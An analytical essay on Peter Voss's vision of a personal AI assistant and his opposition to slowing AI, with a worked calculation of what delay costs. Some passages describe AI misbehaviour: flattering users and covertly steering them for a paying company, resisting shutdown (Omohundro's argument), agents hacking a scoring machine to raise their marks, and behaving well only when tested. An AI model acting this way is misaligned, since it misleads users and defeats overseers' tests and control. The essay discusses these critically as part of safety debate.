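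This is nearly the opposite of a whisper that stops someone from losing their temper. It also shows why owning the assistant would not be enough, since an owner who can adjust it freely may choose the version that agrees with them. A company that wants people to keep using its product may offer that version too. Voss's assistant might avoid flattering its user if Aigo trained it to, but a machine that reasons without fallacies could still learn that its user prefers praise.

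### Friend, psychologist and persuader

Voss wants the assistant to be a friend, a helper and potentially a psychologist, but he does not want it to pretend to be human. On CXOTalk he criticised Google's Duplex, a system that made phone calls with "ums" in its speech, because he thinks it is wrong to fool people about what they are talking to.

The evidence that an assistant could act as a psychologist is promising. Michael Heinz and colleagues tested a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025). They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety. But the people on the waiting list received no treatment or attention, which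 made them an easy comparison to beat. Staff also checked the chatbot's messages and could step in if something went wrong. Nobody would do that for an assistant whose conversations are completely private, unless the user allowed it.

In the 2005 lecture, Voss expected people to tell such an adviser their deepest secrets and rely on it more and more. Soon they would be unable to distinguish its decisions from their own. He welcomed this because they would share in its rationality. But it would also make it very hard to notice if the assistant started to serve someone else. Companies can already change an assistant's character from one day to the next. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

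The influence could be covert, for example if an assistant listed one hotel first without telling the user that the hotel had paid. Open argument can be powerful too. In one experiment, GPT-4 Turbo weakened people's conspiracy beliefs by discussing the evidence with them, much as Voss wants people to discuss their choices with the assistant. Such discussions could make bad advice as persuasive as good advice. Voss's assistant would also have years of knowledge about its user, which the chatbot in the experiment lacked.

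### How Dots and Muse compare

Two products from 2026 resemble what Voss describes. OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, published on September 29, presents Dots as "always-on agents" that can work on their own. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) treats them as rivals to Meta's Muse.

Neither product meets the condition of ownership. Users get Dots through a ChatGPT subscription and Muse through a Meta account, so they depend on a company that can change the product or its price. The assistants can still help their users. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that spots an increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. But Meta earns most of its money from advertising, which gives it a reason to influence what Muse's users buy. Voss's objection to assistants that serve a corporation's agenda therefore applies to Muse in particular,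 even without evidence that Muse steers its users.

Dots come much closer to meeting the condition that an assistant adapt to its user. OpenAI says they learn what matters to the user and look for ways to help before anyone asks. In another of its examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and prepares a refund request. This takes memory, reasoning and initiative, the abilities Voss wants in his diabetes coach. It is less clear how well Muse adapts to its users.

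Dots meet only part of the condition on sharing. OpenAI describes permissions for what a Dot can access and approvals for what it does, and the refund request goes out only after the user agrees. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need approval. These controls limit what the assistant does and whom it contacts, but Voss also wants to keep the provider from controlling the data, which is harder when the provider runs the service. Muse has the same problem, because permission to email a colleague is separate from permission for Meta to use what the agent learns.

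### A basic version for everyone

InTechnology's host asked Voss about the gap between people who have such an assistant and people who don't. Voss expected a basic version to be available to everyone, presumably with a premium price for uses such as research.

The history of Dots gives him some support. At first OpenAI offered them only to Pro subscribers, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that they needed a lot of computing power. About two months later, OpenAI added them to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra charge, which it said more efficient models had made possible. But Plus still costs $20 a month, and OpenAI does not list the free plan among those with Dots. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, also estimated in 2025 that 2.2 billion people were still offline, although Voss expects almost everyone to have an internet connection soon. An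 assistant that runs on the phone itself could help some people without a connection, if they could afford a suitable phone.

Free assistants might also differ from paid ones. An expert quoted in Imagining the Digital Future's *how peoples free will privacy and autonomy could be compromised* expects that a few people will pay for certified independent assistants, while most will use free or very cheap ones from companies that profit by influencing them. OpenAI took a step toward such a split in January 2026, when it announced a test of advertisements for American users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans but not its more expensive ones. It promised that the advertisements would not affect ChatGPT's answers. If the expert is right, most people's assistants would fail Voss's first condition even if everyone had one.

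Voss's best answer is that an assistant on a phone would cost its maker little to run, so it would not need advertisers. That would help, but many free phone apps are also cheap to run and still carry advertisements because their makers want to earn money. Aigo would need another source of income for the basic version, or a public body or charity would have to pay for it.

Basic access would be enough for many purposes. A woman with diabetes, for example, loses nothing if her neighbour has a better coach. But a better assistant could matter when people compete for the same thing. OpenAI says a Dot can watch several websites for apartments that fit its user's budget. If every applicant had an assistant doing this, only one could still get each apartment, and a premium assistant that found the listing first could give its owner the advantage.

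## From expected benefits to opposing a slowdown

Voss told Boom Room in 2026 that the fear of AI killing everyone is "nonsense". He blamed a "cottage industry" of AI doomers, which he thought had attracted billions of dollars and convinced well-meaning young people that AI has to stop. He also said he had written extensively about the risks and did not dismiss them lightly. His optimism goes back at least to Danaylov's *Peter Voss on AI* (2014), an interview that covered friendly AI and morality and was subtitled "Having more intelligence will be good for mankind!"

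In 2024 Voss told InTechnology that he was "not really that concerned about risk from AI directly". But he expects radical abundance to be very disruptive, and he told Boom Room that a good outcome depends partly on who brings AGI to market.

### Three proposals to slow AI

Most prominent proposals ask for less than a complete stop. According to *On the FLI open letter*, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

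Signatories of the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* explains why two people signed after not signing earlier appeals for a pause. They think any good future depends on avoiding existential risk from superintelligence. Voss thinks roughly the reverse, that a good future depends on AGI.

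The mildest proposal is *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from July 2026. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories worked for leading AI companies and included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world needs them later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause. The signatories were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, whereas Voss counts self-improvement among AGI's attractions.

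Voss does not appear to have commented publicly on any of these proposals. He has clearly rejected stopping AI, but his opposition to a six-month pause, or to preparing for a later one, is inferred from his other views.

Voss's known objection to regulation is the risk of regulatory capture. In AvePoint's *A Look into the Future with Artificial General Intelligence*, he warns that large technology companies could shape the rules to protect themselves and stifle innovation. The 2026 letter could invite that suspicion, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. But a limit on only the largest training runs would mainly restrict the largest companies. A licence required for anyone building AGI would be a greater threat to small firms, because a company like Aigo would have to pay for it from a much smaller budget.

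### The argument for speed

Voss has not set out a full argument against delay, but his statements suggest one. He expects AGI to cure diseases and make people much richer, so each year of delay would mean preventable deaths and lost welfare. He also holds that more intelligence makes AI safer, so waiting would add little safety. And he expects AGI to help people through the disruption it causes, because everyone would have a personal assistant.

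The point about the assistant adds little to the case for speed. An assistant that arrived in 2033 could help people adjust as well as one that arrived in 2028, and the extra five years would give governments time to decide how people without wages will get an income. Voss could reply that the disruption has already begun. He told Boom Room that today's AI products undermine people's agency and are meant to addict them, so a delay might leave people with the harm and without the help. But that is as much a reason to improve or restrict those products as to hurry.

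The case therefore depends mostly on how much a delay would cost and how much safety it would buy.

### What a year of delay costs

The following calculation is not Voss's, and its numbers are only illustrative. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, or roughly 62 million. If AGI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would cost about 31 million lives. Extinction would kill everyone. For people alive now, a delay therefore saves more lives than it costs if

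r > d × f × t

Here r is the reduction in the chance of extinction, d is the yearly death rate, f is the share of deaths that AGI would prevent, and t is the length of the delay in years. To justify a one-year delay, r has to be more than 0.0075 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.00375, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4.5% would be enough, but cutting it to 4.8% would not.

| Delay | Deaths AGI would prevent | Who counts | Reduction in extinction risk needed |
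|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | One in ten | People alive now | 0.075 points |
| 1 year | Half | People alive now | 0.375 points |
| 1 year | All | People alive now | 0.75 points |
| 10 years | Half | People alive now | about 3.75 points |
| 1 year | Half | People alive now and everyone born in the next 1,000 years | about 0.02 points |

If the total risk of extinction is below 0.375%, a one-year delay would do people alive now more harm than good, even if it removed all of that risk. Voss gives no figure, but his remarks suggest that he thinks the risk is very low. Someone who puts it at 5% would favour the delay if a year of safety work could remove about a thirteenth of it.

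The calculation leaves out the welfare people would gain from abundance. Suppose AGI made every year of life 10% better and the average person had 40 years left. Each person would then lose the equivalent of 44 years to extinction and a tenth of a year to a one-year delay. Avoiding the loss from delay would alone justify accepting about 0.23 percentage points of extra extinction risk.

Other omissions make delay look more harmful than it is. Many of the people who die in a given year are old, so unless AGI also reversed ageing, saving them would add fewer years of life to each than extinction would take from the average person. A one-year delay to AGI might delay new treatments by less than a year if clinical trials are the slowest step. Scientists could also keep using existing AI during a pause.

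Counting future people changes the result much more. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, the next thousand years would add 130 billion people, or 16 for everyone alive today. If their lives count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by only about one in 4,500 is enough to justify a year's delay. Taking this reasoning much further, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

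In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only what would be best for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. In a simple example, people have 40 years left on average, but successful superintelligence would give them 1,400. Building it then gives them more expected years than never building it, unless the chance of catastrophe is above about 97%.

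This supports Voss's view that never building AGI would be an enormous loss. It is a much weaker argument against a short delay, because a patient can choose surgery and still wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom's models allow for safety to improve over time, and under many assumptions the best course in them is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it fully. A critic can also reject Bostrom's starting point, which leaves out future generations, the consideration that dominated his earlier paper. Voss would need to leave them out too, or show that the risk is tiny.

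### Whether a short pause would stay short

Matthew Barnett raises a different objection in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He sympathizes with some arguments for brief pauses and accepts that many kinds of AI regulation may be desirable. But he thinks there is a considerable chance that society will end up with an indefinite ban, so in his view we must also weigh the downsides of a very long pause.

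Even a small chance that a pause would last much longer than planned would greatly increase the benefit needed to justify it. If a planned one-year pause had a 10% chance of lasting 30 years, its expected length would be 3.9 years. By the earlier calculation, it would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points instead of 0.4.

The best answer to Barnett is that a later government can lift a ban, whereas extinction is permanent. Moving too fast could also bring about the ban he fears, because a disaster might lead the public to demand one. A pause with agreed conditions for ending it seems less likely to become permanent than a ban that politicians pass in a panic. This is a reason to have the tools that the 2026 signatories asked for ready before anyone needs them.

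### Whether more intelligence makes AI safer

Voss attributes the danger of today's AI to its lack of intelligence. He says in Agiledrop's *What’s missing in today’s artificial intelligence* that it "doesn't know what it doesn't know". He gave Boom Room the example of a chatbot that agrees with a user who talks about suicide. In his view, the chatbot doesn't understand human values, and its makers have optimised it to predict the next word, keep people engaged and agree with them.

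Voss is probably right that many ordinary failures come from a lack of intelligence. A system that understood the conversation and knew its own limits would give fewer wrong answers and might recognise when a user needed help. But being "optimised badly" is different from being "not smart enough", and more intelligence would not stop a system from flattering users if a company rewards flattery.

Voss also expects true AGI to be "hyperrational" and to lack the drives for survival and reproduction that evolution gave people. He told The Troubadour Podcast that it would arrive at principles much like those of Objectivism without reading Ayn Rand. But Rand based values on a living being's need to act to stay alive. In *The Objectivist Ethics*, she argued that a robot that nothing could harm or destroy would have no values. An AGI with no interest in its own survival might work out what is good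 for people, but by her argument, it would have no reason to care.

Voss seems to answer that AGI's makers would supply the reason. He told Boom Room that people must design AGI to promote human flourishing and train that value into it. He also thinks this training would be easy to correct. If his team found that it had taught its system something harmful at the level of a three-year-old, it could change the lesson and retrain the system. Cheap training does have this advantage, provided the developers notice the problem. But his answer also means that safety comes from the values and the testing, not from intelligence alone. Developing reliable tests takes time, which a slowdown could provide.

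A machine can also behave dangerously without evolved drives. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that systems with very different goals would tend to seek resources and protect themselves, because doing so helps with almost any goal. For instance, an AI told to maximize sales would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

Suppose a company scores a group of AI agents on how well they find security flaws. The agents might work out that they could score higher by breaking into the computer that holds the marking scheme, although nobody asked them to.

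Voss could say that truly intelligent agents would understand that nobody wanted this. But less capable agents could not carry out the break-in, so greater ability would make the group more dangerous, even if it lacked judgement. The agents would pursue a higher score because of how developers train and test AI, without needing anything like a "selfish gene".

Older research on truthfulness helps separate the effects of ability and training. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked language models questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful, probably because they were better at imitating what people write, including the mistakes.

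OpenAI later used the same test in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before OpenAI trained GPT-4 on human feedback, the model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. Afterward it did much better, so most of the gain seems to have come from that training rather than from greater ability. These models are old, though, and truthfulness is only one part of safety.

Researchers could study more dangerous behaviour, such as cheating on tasks, in a similar way. They could compare more and less capable models that had received the same safety training, and measure one model's behaviour before and after that training. If the more capable models cheated less in the first comparison, intelligence would be part of the reason, since a model that can solve a task honestly has less need to cheat. But a more capable model may also be better at recognising a test and behaving well during it. If cheating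 fell only in the second comparison, the improvement would come from safety training, and extra time for safety work would be valuable. The truthfulness results don't settle this, but they give little support to the idea that intelligence is enough.

### What limits on computing power would do

One way to slow AI is to limit the largest training runs. Voss's premises imply that such a limit would barely delay the AGI he wants, although he does not draw this conclusion. He believes that LLMs, which need those runs, can never become AGI, and he told InTechnology that the systems Aigo is building will run on a five-year-old laptop. More intelligence would take more computing power, but Aigo could use far more before reaching a limit designed for the biggest data centres.

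Such a limit might even help Aigo. Voss complained to Bigeye that the success of LLMs had "sucked all of the oxygen out of the air" for other approaches. If investors could no longer put billions into larger LLMs, some might look for an alternative. Aigo would lose little as a user of LLMs, since Voss told Boom Room that they make his programmers perhaps 10% more productive at best. He also wants to draw common-sense knowledge from LLMs, but existing models could still supply it.

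If Voss is right about LLMs, the harm from delaying AGI is therefore a weak objection to this kind of limit. People would lose some benefits from better LLMs, but they would not have to wait much longer for AGI. If he is wrong and LLMs lead to AGI, a limit could lead to a great many deaths by delaying it. But that AGI would come from technology he considers badly designed, built by companies he thinks want to win no matter what, so his reasons for expecting AGI to be safe would no longer apply.

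A ban on superintelligence itself would affect Voss more, because it would depend on what a system can do rather than how much computing power it uses. If he is right about the hardware, the ban would also be very hard to enforce, because inspectors can find a huge data centre but could not check every laptop. This supports the view that a worldwide ban would fail, but it also makes the technology more worrying. If developers can retrain an AGI in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, someone who obtained a copy might be able to remove the values that Voss wants developers to build in.
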